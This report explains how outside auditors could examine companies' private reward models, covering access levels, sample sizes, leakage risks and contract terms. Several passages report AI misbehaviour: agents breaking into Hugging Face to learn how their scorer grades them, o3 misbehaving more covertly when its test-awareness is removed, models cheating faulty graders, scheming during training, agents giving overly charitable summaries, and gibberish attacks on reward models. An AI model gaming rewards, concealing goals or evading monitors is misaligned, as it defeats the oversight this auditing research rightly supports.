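| Written material: annotator guidelines, rubrics, data composition | Finding gaps in the instructions, such as a missing definition of harm (P) | Checking whether annotators, AI judges or reward models followed the instructions (I) | Rivals copying the rubric or the data recipe (I) |
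| Scoring access | Testing for length, style, tone and dialect biases; searching for unnamed biases; repeating benchmark results (P) | Settling whether training data overlapped with a benchmark (P); tracing a bias to the labels or the base model (I) | Gaming of the reward model (P); copying of it (I) |
| Sample of preference data with annotator identifiers | Reading, relabelling, and comparing chosen with rejected answers (P); checking each annotator's consistency, if items repeat (P) | Knowing which patterns the reward model learned (P); finding rare problems (I) | Exposure of annotators' or users' personal information; loss of part of the dataset (I) |
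| Weights and internal values | Running every scoring test in any number (P); repairing some biases without retraining (P) | Tracing a bias to particular labels; seeing how the developer weighted several signals (I) | Theft of the reward model (I) |
| Training outputs with their rewards, plus decision records | Finding which signal favoured a habit, and what staff knew before a launch (P, but only by the developer's own staff) | Showing what a different reward would have produced, without a new training run (I) | Exposure of training methods and user conversations; evidence for lawsuits (I) |

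The levels of access are not cumulative. Anyone can download Skywork's flagship reward model and test it without limit, but nobody outside the company can search its training data. Anthropic, by contrast, has released its Helpful and Harmless data but not the reward models it trained on them.

A sample of preference data is good for finding common flaws. Four hundred random pairs are enough to estimate the share with a given flaw to within 5 percentage points. The auditor should draw the sample, because a developer who picks it could leave out the worst batches. Samples are less useful for finding rare problems. If 1,000 pairs in a dataset of a million overlap with a benchmark, a sample of 400 has only a 33% chance of containing any of them. To check for this kind of overlap, the developer could run the auditor's search script on the complete dataset and hand over only the matches.

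Tracing a bias to its source requires more than any single level of access. Christian and colleagues could attribute differences in values to the base models because they could compare public reward models from the same families and train new ones themselves. An auditor of a private reward model has no such related models to compare, so the developer would have to supply the base model and the preference data, and someone would have to pay for the retraining.

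Access to a model's weights does not make up for having too few test examples. *reward-lens* (2026), a software toolkit for examining the inside of reward models, comes with tests for five biases, each using one to three pairs of answers. On the confidence test, a Skywork model penalised confident answers by about two standard deviations and ArmoRM favoured them by more than two, but the test has only two pairs, so either result could be chance. The repetition test has a single pair and returns an infinite effect. The paper recommends building larger sets to reach firm conclusions.

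### The general argument about access

Most writing about access concerns finished AI systems, not reward models. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access, in which an auditor submits inputs and sees outputs, from white-box access, which adds the weights and all internal values. Grey-box access lies in between, for example when the auditor also sees word probabilities. The paper uses "outside-the-box" for access to training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

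There are several arguments against relying on black-box access alone. An AI system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors miss rare failures. A developer who knows the test questions can change the outputs on those questions without fixing the flaw. Outputs also seldom show what caused a flaw.

One of their examples concerns an assistant that might pander to users' politics. Black-box tests can provide evidence against this only by collecting cases in which it doesn't pander. It would be stronger evidence if a classifier reading the assistant's internal activations couldn't tell whether the user had revealed being liberal or conservative. The assistant would then seem to have no information to pander with, although a better classifier might still find some.

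Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box testing to biology without a microscope. They also list several techniques that need the internal values of only one layer of a model, so an auditor can sometimes work without access to the full weights.

Scoring access is black-box access to the reward model but outside-the-box access to the assistant, whose users never see a score. A developer may therefore consider it generous while an auditor considers it the bare minimum. It is also more useful for finding unexpected flaws than the general argument implies. Wang and colleagues found the preference for triple spaces using only inputs and scores.

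Developers have argued for less access. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union on its draft AI Act, Google wrote that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

The objections about trade secrets and security have more substance. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that evaluators could use word probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, and that competitors could copy a company's methods for selecting data. An evaluator who works for several companies may also carry know-how from one to another, and preparing the access takes staff time. They think companies can manage most of these risks with safeguards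 common in other industries. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be the greater risk, since rivals regularly try to hire them. They also suspect some developers fear what a deeper audit would find.

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities:

- **Access Level 1** provides the model's outputs, including its written reasoning and outputs from checkpoints saved during training, with minimal information about the training data.
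- **Access Level 2** adds word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and the ability to fine-tune it.
- **Access Level 3** adds all internal values and a detailed breakdown of the datasets and how the company selected them.

Evaluators would have at least 20 business days at the first two levels and longer at the third. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release had about a week. Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide the second level today. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

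None of the three levels includes a reward model, but the first two could support some methods of reconstructing the reward from a trained model. *IR³* needs only answers from the model before and after training, which the checkpoints at Level 1 could supply. The formula for the implicit reward also needs the probability that each version gives to an answer, which requires Level 2. Both uses are inferences, and they would work only if the developer included the checkpoint from just before the relevant training stage and, for the formula, returned probabilities for answers that the auditor supplies.

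The newest argument for white-box access is that models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning. When researchers deleted passages where o3 speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Ordinary customers can't edit a model's reasoning, so the experiment needed special access. Apollo wants evaluators to see a model's internal numerical values too, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Apollo has a stake in what access evaluators get, since it evaluates models for the leading AI companies.

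This argument applies only partly to reward models, which return a number and take no actions. Still, an AI judge might recognise test material, and a reward model might score familiar benchmark material differently, as Skywork's flagship possibly did. Apollo Research also proposes a standard that fits reward signals better. If a company's own evaluators relied on some form of access, outside evaluators should get the equivalent, unless the company can show that they don't need it. OpenAI's staff traced the goblins using stored training outputs and their rewards, so by this standard an outsider checking that account should see those outputs and rewards too.

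### Measuring what access is worth

These arguments leave open how much each further step of access improves an audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this for three audit tasks. For each task they trained a *probe*, a small neural network that does the auditor's job, and varied three resources:

- access, from the audited model's final answer, through its raw score or word probabilities, to its hidden layers, beginning with the one closest to the output;
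- data, meaning the number of queries or transcripts;
- computing power, measured by the number of parameters in the probe.

They ran every combination 64 times, with different random choices each time.

In the fairness task, the probe estimated how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, deliberately giving some large gaps and others small ones, and let the probe see between 4 and 100 queries. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

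Access mattered much more for detecting manipulation. The researchers simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the prediction was reversed but had about the same confidence. A probe that saw only the predictions had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries it had. On average, adding the raw score raised the AUC by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input added 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and the size of the probe hardly mattered once it was above the minimum.

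The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Instructions hidden from the probe told the models either to answer true-or-false questions honestly or to deceive the user. One hidden layer raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer raised it by at most 0.01. The probe reached an AUC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times as large raised the AUC by at most 0.035.

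The averages hide differences between models. Using only the text, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from Mistral, so full access helped far more with the Mistral model. The probes also performed poorly on kinds of lies that weren't in their training data, such as a model denying that it knows something. With all the data and full access, the AUC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on other kinds. More data usually made this slightly worse, and so did more access for one kind of lie, perhaps because the probe had learned details specific to its training examples.

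Some of the published results are optimistic because the researchers plotted whichever of the 64 runs performed best on the test data. This probably affects the absolute figures more than the comparisons between resources.

None of the audited systems was a reward model, and no task involved preference labels, rubrics or training records. The fairness result applies best to reward models because bias strength, like the fairness measure, is a difference between two averages of outputs. An auditor measuring bias strength should therefore gain more from testing extra pairs than from access to hidden layers.

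The manipulation result suggests a weakness of scoring access. A developer could return scores from a cleaner reward model than the one it used in training, and an auditor who saw only those scores would probably not notice. Access to hidden layers might help, but it would be more direct to rescore some stored training outputs and compare the results with the rewards recorded during training. This requires some of the access listed in the last row of the access table.

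The diminishing returns may carry over too. The repair by Fein and colleagues and the adjustment in *BIASREDUCER* both work on the list of numbers from which a reward model computes its score. A developer could return that list with each score without sharing the weights. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the list has 4,096 numbers. An auditor with slightly more than 4,096 sufficiently varied answers could therefore also work out the final scoring step by solving linear equations, though the rest of the model would stay hidden.

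Goyal and colleagues conclude that the three resources can partly replace one another, which would give auditors and developers room to negotiate. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful that one kind of access can replace another. They argue, for example, that even an auditor with the full training dataset may find it very hard to detect a hidden trigger from outputs. For reward signals, whether one kind of access can replace another depends on the audit question. A few hundred extra pairs can make up for a lack of access to hidden layers when an auditor is testing the strength of a bias, but an auditor cannot learn from scores alone who labelled a pair or what instructions that person had.

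### A ten-feature audit in numbers

Suppose an auditor wants to test a private reward model for ten features, such as length, lists, hedging, flattery and jargon. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at about 5%, the auditor applies the Bonferroni correction and tests each feature at a threshold of 0.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of pairs per feature is

n = ((2.81 + 0.84) / d)²

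where 2.81 corresponds to the threshold, 0.84 to the 80% chance, and d is the average score difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. For a small effect of d = 0.2, n is 333. Some rewrites will fail, so the auditor plans for 400 pairs. With double rewriting, both answers in a pair are new texts, which gives

10 features × 400 pairs × 2 scores = 8,000 scores

Using three rewriting models instead of one triples the number. Repeating the audit on five topics multiplies it by five, but may be worthwhile because a bias can reverse from one topic to the next.

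| Audit | Scores needed |
|---|---|
| Ten features, one rewriting model | 8,000 |
| Ten features, three rewriting models | 24,000 |
| The same on each of five topics | 120,000 |
| Automated search for unnamed biases, one topic | About 11,000 |
| Automated search, 20 topics | About 225,000 |
| Every one-word answer to one question (Llama vocabulary) | About 128,000 |
| Every one-word answer to 54 questions | About 6.9 million |

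The figures for the automated search are calculated from the settings Wang and colleagues published. Their search tests 64 features on 16 prompts, then runs four rounds with up to 80 features on 32 prompts each. Assuming one answer per prompt, that makes up to about 11,000 rewrites per topic. Their final test of the surviving features took another 4,320 rewrites from each of three rewriting models. They report that most of the cost came from the AI judge, so the reward model's scores were a minor expense.

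An auditor can identify candidate biases with far fewer scores. *RewardExplainer* used 50 scored pairs to find six possible biases in a public reward model, including preferences for redundant elaboration and for polished or prestigious language. But it also had to score rewritten answers to check these biases.

### Could the scores help someone copy the reward model?

Any estimate of the risk of copying has to be inferred from the available results, which come from training reward models on ordinary preference labels. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on 20,000 pairs labelled by an AI judge. *Patterning in Practice* shows how well a model trained on a whole dataset can perform. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on Skywork's public 80,000-pair dataset averaged 66.9% on RM-Bench, almost matching the 67.6% of Skywork's own 27-billion-parameter model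 trained on the same data. Skywork's flagship model, with 40 million pairs, averaged 96.0%.

The basic ten-feature audit produces 4,000 pairs, but someone copying the reward model could extract more, because any two answers to the same prompt form a pair. If the auditor uses the same 400 prompts for every feature, each prompt has 20 scored answers. These form 190 pairs per prompt, or 76,000 in total, nearly as many as in Skywork's dataset. A score gap also contains more information than a "chosen" label. However, the 20 answers to each prompt are mostly rewrites of the same text, and 400 prompts cover little of what users ask. A model trained on these pairs would probably learn how the original scores the ten features and little else.

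The risk grows with the number and variety of prompts. The five-topic version of the audit involves 2,000 prompts and 120,000 scores, enough to make a partial copy plausible. An automated search over 20 topics would reveal more. Someone with that many scores might not need a copy, because the scores can train an assistant directly. The experiment that transferred a preference for lists to a Llama 3 assistant used about 295,000 scores, and the basic audit would supply less than 3% of that number.

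A developer can keep the risk of copying low by capping the number of scores, agreeing on the prompts in advance and checking the query log. An audit needs many matched versions of a few answers, whereas copying needs varied ones, so their queries look different in the log. A rival that only wants a good general reward model can download one for free, so the private model is worth copying mainly for what the company has added, such as its own standards for safety or tone.

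### Gaming the scores

Gaming a reward model is better documented than copying one. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, 2026) used only the scores a reward model returned to find meaningless text that Skywork's second-generation Llama model scored at 43.8 on average, compared with 17.5 for answers written by GPT-5. Each training step of their search used 512 scores, so the 8,000 scores in the basic audit would cover about 15 steps, and the 120,000 in the larger audit would cover about 234. The larger audit therefore deserves closer supervision.

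Practising on public reward models seems a poor substitute for access to the private model being audited. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports successful attacks on three leading reward models, each with different weaknesses. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, and another to answers without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all to other reward models.

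An outsider can do little with knowledge of such a weakness, because the public can't normally submit text to a company's reward model. The knowledge is more useful if the company also uses that model to screen the assistant's answers or to select training examples from public text. The developer has more reason to worry about its own training, which also searches for high-scoring answers and may find the same weakness.

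A cautious developer might tell the auditor only which of two answers scored higher. The auditor could then measure how often the model prefers one kind of answer, but not the strength of a bias. This restriction would not fully protect the reward model, because even binary outputs can be used to train another model. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) describes training a model with yes-or-no judgements from GPT-5 mini, whose weights are private. If the judge says yes with probability p, the share of yes answers in K independent calls estimates p with variance p(1 − p)/K. With ten calls, the standard error can be as high as 0.16, so ranking by this estimate often puts answers of similar quality in the wrong order.

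Providing only verdicts makes misuse slower and less precise but does not prevent it. A reward model, unlike a sampled judge, would give practically the same verdict each time, so repeating the question would reveal nothing new. A determined user could still estimate where an answer ranks by comparing it with a series of reference answers.

### The minimum access for each question

The table assumes that the developer supplies what it claims to. To verify this, an auditor also needs some recorded rewards to compare with fresh scores. Questions about the mix of signals or the company's decisions require a training-run assessment, which is an outside review of the checkpoints, data, reward signals and decisions behind a model's post-training.

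| Audit question | Minimum access |
|---|---|
| Do the instructions for annotators or AI judges match the developer's promises? | Guidelines and rubrics |
| How reliable are the labels? | A random sample of several hundred preference pairs |
| Do annotators contradict themselves? | Preference data with annotator identifiers and repeated items |
| Does the reward model favour any of ten suspected features? | About 8,000 scores |
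| Does it have biases that nobody has named? | About 11,000 scores per topic, plus a final test |
| Does it judge dialects equally well? | Scores for matched texts in each dialect |
| Did a bias come from the labels or the base model? | The preference data, the base model and computing power for retraining |
| Is a benchmark score repeatable? | Scores, with the software version and settings |
| Did the training data overlap with the benchmark? | A search of the complete dataset, which the developer can run |
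| Can a bias be removed without retraining? | The internal values from which the model computes each score |
| Did a flaw in the reward reach the assistant? | Scores, and answers from the assistant before and after training |
| Which of several signals caused a habit? | Training outputs with a separate reward from each signal, and the signals' weights |
| Did the developer know about a problem before launch? | Decision records and internal test results |

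## Arrangements for letting outsiders examine private reward signals

A company can let outsiders examine its private reward signals through arrangements that range from publishing the reward model to hosting auditors in its offices. The table compares seven of these arrangements. Most of its entries are inferences from how each arrangement works.

| Arrangement | Who runs the tests | What outsiders see | Main cost | Independence | What could leak |
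|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the reward model or a data sample | Anyone | The weights, or some preference pairs | Loss of exclusive use; removing personal data | Very high | Everything in the release |
| Scoring service | The auditor | Scores | Running the service and checking the query log | High, if the auditor picks the prompts | A partial copy of the reward model |
| Tests written by the auditor and run by the developer | The developer | Scores or summaries | A little staff time | Low | Very little from the developer, but it learns the auditor's tests |
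| Work on the developer's machines | The auditor | Data, weights or records, with limits on what leaves | Secure machines and staff support | Medium | Secrets short enough to remember |
| Embedded evaluators | An outsider working inside the company | Internal systems and conversations | Weeks or months of skilled work | Medium | Much of what employees know |
| Government institute | Officials | Whatever an agreement or law provides | Public money | High towards the company, lower towards the government | The same secrets, under official secrecy |
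| Secure hardware or cryptographic proofs | Software that both sides have checked | Only the agreed result | Engineering and computing power | High, if the software is sound | Very little |

### Publishing the reward model

Most of what outsiders know about reward models comes from public ones, so the simplest arrangement is for more companies to publish theirs. *On the importance of open sourcing reward models* argues that this would also lower the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making an AI system behave as intended. A small developer, for example, could train its assistant with a good public reward model instead of paying for its own preference labels.

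Critics object that public reward models are easier to game. Website owners already write pages to please search engines, and they could adjust dishonest text until it scored highly on a public reward model that a company used to select training examples. Less careful developers might also train too hard against a public reward model and release assistants that exploit its errors.

A developer could publish one reward model for training and keep another hidden for testing. Since known attacks transfer poorly between reward models, testing with the hidden one would probably reveal many exploits, but not biases that both models inherited from the same base model or preference data.

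A company could instead publish an outdated reward model, which rivals have less reason to copy. Auditors could use it to check claims about older assistants and to practise their methods. The length tests on Skywork's two generations of reward models showed that biases can change between generations, so auditors couldn't assume that the outdated model's successor has the same ones.

### Scoring services and tests run by the developer

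A company can let outsiders score text with its reward model through a hosted service while keeping the weights private. In 2023, Interconnects' *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models* called on OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading company to offer researchers such a service. The post suggests that none existed because companies may have expected nobody to use it, or feared that rivals would use it to reproduce their models. It argues that the risk to intellectual property is smaller than the risk from offering access to the assistants, since other developers were already training on answers from GPT-4 and Claude.

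One example in the Interconnects post is ChatGPT's moral advice, which researchers had found to be inconsistent but able to influence users' judgement. The post suggests that the reward model may be inconsistent too. An auditor with scoring access could test this by wording one dilemma several ways, scoring answers that recommend opposite choices, and checking whether the wording changes which choice scores higher.

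However, a service that scores text can't cover every reward signal. The post predicts that companies will reward chatbots based on users' behaviour, such as whether people ask for a new answer or close the tab halfway through one. To examine such rewards, an auditor would need usage records or access to any model the company had trained to predict the behaviour.

In a cheaper arrangement, the auditor sends test pairs to the developer, which scores them and returns the results without giving the auditor access to its systems. The developer sees the tests and could train on them, so the auditor should hold some pairs back for the next release. The auditor also can't easily follow up a strange result. A fixed set of tests would almost certainly have missed the preference for triple spaces, for example.

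### Bulk secrets and short secrets

An auditor can't answer questions about labels, training records or the mix of reward signals from scores alone, and so will usually have to work on the company's own machines. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) divides the secrets at risk into diffuse ones, such as training data, which are valuable only in bulk, and concentrated ones, such as the details of an algorithm or the source of a dataset, which fit into a few sentences.

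A cap on how much data can leave the machine works well for protecting secrets that are spread across a large amount of data. If a preference pair takes up 4 kilobytes and the auditor may export one megabyte a day, the auditor has enough room for statistics, charts and a few dozen example pairs. Copying a dataset of a million pairs, at 250 pairs a day, would take about 11 years.

Limiting how much information an auditor can take away does not protect a secret short enough to memorize, so companies rely on non-disclosure agreements. This is a problem for audits of reward signals, because some of the most important facts about them are very short. For example, the weights given to the reward signals behind the sycophantic GPT-4o update would be only a few numbers.

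Goyal and colleagues describe a spectrum of arrangements. At one end, a few embedded evaluators have deep access, and at the other, many outside auditors have less access but more independence. Embedded evaluators can ask employees what a record means and learn where to look next, but each of them learns many of the company's secrets, and they depend on its goodwill to be allowed back.

METR, a research non-profit that assesses risks from advanced AI, works with several competing companies and sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know about a company's unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. This means fewer colleagues can check their work.

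Government institutes don't need a fee from the company they examine, and their staff may face legal penalties for leaks. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, with deeper access than most private evaluators get. But a government may have its own reasons for keeping the findings secret.

Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor, could let the auditor's tests and the developer's model run together without either side seeing the other's material. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the British institute, so far only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. A developer could go further with a zero-knowledge proof, proving that a score came from a particular reward model without revealing anything else about the model. The auditor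 would still need evidence that the developer had trained its assistant with the same reward model.

### Training-run assessments

The most detailed proposal for outside access to reward signals is Apollo Research's plan for third-party training-run assessments, published in July 2026. It includes reward models and training environments among the things to inspect. (A training environment is a set of tasks together with whatever grades the attempts.)

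The proposal focuses mainly on scheming, in which an AI pursues goals its developers don't want while hiding its intentions or abilities. A model might show such goals partway through training and later learn to conceal them, in which case testing the finished model would not reveal them. Apollo Research is very uncertain about this but considers it likely. The case for inspecting reward signals does not depend on this possibility, because even ordinary flattery is hard to trace to its source from behaviour alone.

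An auditor can test checkpoints, the versions of a model that the developer saved during training, without seeing any training data. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and return the model's outputs, or it can let the auditor query the checkpoints directly. Direct access is more useful because the auditor can adapt the questions to earlier answers. Checkpoint tests could have shown when ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins began and that it also grew outside the Nerdy personality, but not which reward favoured it.

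These tests carry risks for the developer. Rivals could train on a model's written reasoning if they obtained enough of it, but capping how much can be exported would prevent that. A developer that runs an auditor's code also has to make sure the code is safe. Apollo Research suggests scanning it with coding agents first.

In a *data inspection*, the auditor examines the material used in training. From least to most sensitive, the material consists of the written examples the model learned to imitate, then the environments and reward models, and finally the *rollouts*, which are records of the model's attempts at its training tasks.

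Rollouts are the most sensitive because an auditor can't interpret them without knowing how the training algorithm works. In one common method, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training encourages those that score above the group's average and discourages the others. An answer with a reward of 0.6 is therefore encouraged if the group's average is 0.5 but discouraged if it is 0.8. The auditor also has to know whether the developer gives bad answers a low reward, which discourages them, or filters them out, so that the model learns nothing from them.

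Inspectors examine the data to find out whether a problem has a local cause, such as a broken reward model, or comes from weak pressure across hundreds of environments. A local cause is easier to fix, and Apollo Research worries that a developer's staff will be under pressure to conclude that they have found one. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. This is some evidence that access to data helps, but the successful team also had the weights, so the result doesn't show how much the data contributed.

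In a process review, outsiders read the developer's log of what it noticed during training and how it responded. If a model learns to cheat a faulty grader, for example, the developer might fix the grader and restart from an earlier checkpoint, or keep the current model and add examples of better behaviour. Each decision may be reasonable, but a long series of them can teach the model to avoid whatever its developers notice. The main worry is that if staff add nicer-looking reasoning to the training data whenever they see something alarming, the model's written reasoning may stop revealing problems that still exist.

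A redacted log would expose less intellectual property than the data. But nobody yet knows how much of this correction is acceptable, and the log contains only what the developer chose to record. An auditor could compare the log with a random sample of internal test results to see whether it leaves out warning signs.

### Small pilots first

Outsiders can't develop good methods without access, and developers are reluctant to give sensitive access to people without proven methods. Apollo Research suggests three ways to start:

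- *Narrow slices.* The developer and the auditor pick two nearby checkpoints that behave very differently, and the developer shares only the training data used between them.
- *Outdated runs.* They work out the methods on an old training run, whose secrets have lost much of their value.
- *Remote inspection.* The auditor writes instructions for an AI judge, the developer runs the judge on the training data, and the auditor receives scores. The developer can also return a few examples, such as those with the highest scores or those on which two judges disagree most.

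A narrow slice of a training run would suit the study of a habit that appears suddenly, but it would be less useful for one that builds up gradually, because neighbouring checkpoints would differ little. An outdated run would suit questions about reward models well, because the auditor could compare its reward signals with the known behaviour of a released assistant. Remote inspection works only if the auditor knows what to look for, and Apollo Research expects that improving the instructions for the inspection will require some raw data.

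The assessments could run alongside training, so they wouldn't have to delay a release. Apollo Research, which plans to carry out such assessments itself, doubts that developers will want them for their own benefit. Finding a broken reward model a few days earlier might save a company a lot of money, but its own engineers are better placed to find faults that hurt the product. Outsiders are most useful for problems a company has little incentive to look for.

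Developers already do some of this work internally, but their joint position on outside assessment is more cautious. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (August 2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm safety claims and supplement a company's expertise. It describes them as a complement to internal assessments of a model's capabilities and safeguards. Inspecting reward signals would go beyond both kinds of assessment.

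### What outside investigators have been allowed to do

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how an automated scorer would grade them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings and the terms they worked under in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three are from METR and the other is from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

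The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI had agreed to seven questions, one of which it had requested. The investigators could request data but couldn't retrieve it directly, and they couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models.

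The agreement excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training. One researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they followed instructions from agents they had just met, but the investigators couldn't pursue this. OpenAI also redacted some information about how it had trained the main model. If the investigators had been able to inspect the data, they could have checked whether any reward signal had encouraged this kind of cooperation.

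The return visits gave the investigators much more data. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit it added 1,196 more, found through a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board. To test how complete the data was, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. An auditor of reward signals could use the same check by drawing random outputs from the training log and asking for the reward assigned to each.

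The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed errors and overly charitable summaries in the agents' work, and couldn't rule out deliberate deception. An auditor who uses the audited company's own model to analyse preference data takes a similar risk.

OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts at an early stage, which is unusually open, but it kept control over which questions the investigators could answer and what they could publish. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent, while Goyal and colleagues cite its terms as a sign that auditors' authority remains unresolved.

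METR had broader access for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) says METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and received non-public information about how the companies used them. A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's agents. METR gave each company a private report and published another covering all four, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

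METR considered the incentives that the companies' training created, but it relied partly on the companies' own statements about that training. For example, it concluded that monitoring the models' written reasoning was likely to work, partly because the companies said they hadn't intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. An auditor with access to the reward signals and training records could check such a statement directly.

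METR's summary lists no test of a private reward model, and the Hugging Face investigation excluded training. As of January 2026, outside evaluators rarely if ever received a company's training data or even basic documentation of its training. The best public evidence about private reward signals still comes from companies' own accounts, such as OpenAI's post about the goblins.

### Checking that the audited reward model is the real one

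A developer might give an auditor the wrong reward model, by mistake or on purpose. The auditor can check this as follows:

1. Before the audit, the developer calculates a cryptographic hash of the reward model's file and gives it to the auditor. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The auditor draws random records from the training log. Each contains a prompt, an answer and the score the answer received during training.
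3. The auditor scores the same answers again with the audited reward model.
4. The developer explains any differences too large to be rounding errors.

The hash shows only that nobody has swapped the file since the audit began, and rescoring a sample of the training records links the file to the training run. If a different reward model produced a fraction f of the records, a random sample of n records has a (1 − f)^n chance of containing none of them. If f is 5%, a sample of 59 records has a 95% chance of including at least one. The auditor needs 299 records for the same chance if f is 1%.

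The comparison works only if the log contains the raw score from each reward signal. Developers often rescale scores, combine them with others or subtract a penalty for length, and the final reward would then differ from the audited model's score even if the developer had done nothing wrong. The log also has to show which version of the reward model was in use, in case the developer updated it during training. The auditor can find out how large rounding errors can be by scoring the same texts with different batch sizes.

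A dishonest developer could still forge the log by rescoring old answers with a cleaner reward model. If the developer gives an outside party a hash of each day's log during training, the auditor could detect any later change, but not logs that were false from the start.

The auditor can test the log itself by repeating a short stretch of training. They start from a saved checkpoint, apply the logged answers and rewards, and check whether the result closely matches the next checkpoint. If the logged rewards were false, the weights would generally move in a different direction. The test requires the developer's exact settings and a lot of computing power, and the stretch has to be short because rounding differences accumulate.

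A less demanding but weaker test uses the implicit reward formula to calculate which answers became more probable between two checkpoints. The auditor then checks whether the audited reward model gives those answers higher scores. Suppose the reward model clearly penalises flattery, yet flattering answers became steadily more likely during the stage in which the developer says it used that model. Another reward signal or a side effect of training could be responsible, but the developer would need to explain the discrepancy.

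### Contract terms

Unless a law sets the terms of an audit, the parties negotiate them. Six of these terms largely determine whether outsiders can believe the result.

| Term | Weak version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A fixed list of questions that the developer approves | The auditor can add questions when the evidence raises them |
| Query rights | The developer selects the data or runs the tests | The auditor writes the prompts and draws the samples |
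| Redaction | The developer can remove anything non-public | The developer can remove only listed kinds of secrets, and the report marks each cut |
| Publication | The developer decides whether a report appears | The auditor can publish after a fixed period for factual corrections |
| Payment | The developer pays and chooses the next auditor | The money comes from elsewhere, or at least doesn't depend on the findings |
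| Use of the tests | No rule | The developer can't keep the tests or train on them |

Some redaction is unavoidable, since a report on a reward signal could reveal the company's rubric or the weights of its signals. Investigators can still tell readers whether the missing material matters. The Hugging Face report, for example, opens by stating that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. In a reward audit, the auditor might publish the size and direction of each bias and leave out the test prompts and the rubric.

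Payment is a harder problem because an auditor may hope for more work from the same client, even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. METR is funded by donations, although AI companies have given it free access and model credits. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropy too unpredictable and proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund. Each company would then have less power over an auditor's income, but together they could still cut off the money unless their contributions were binding.

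### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels, a scale from early 2026, grade how much confidence an audit of a leading AI company can support. The cost figures are rough estimates for audits of whole systems or companies, so an audit of one reward model should cost much less. The last column applies the scale to reward signals.

| Level | Time and cost | Typical access | What it could mean for a reward signal |
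|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Outputs from several versions of a model, plus a few private documents | Testing ten features with scores, and trusting the developer about which reward model it is |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internal values, samples of training data and logs, decision records, interviews | Rescoring training records and reviewing the decisions before a launch |
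| 3: high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | All weights, training data and detailed logs, with authority to examine anything | Checking every reward signal whenever the developer changes it |
| 4: very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Detecting a developer that actively forges its reward records |

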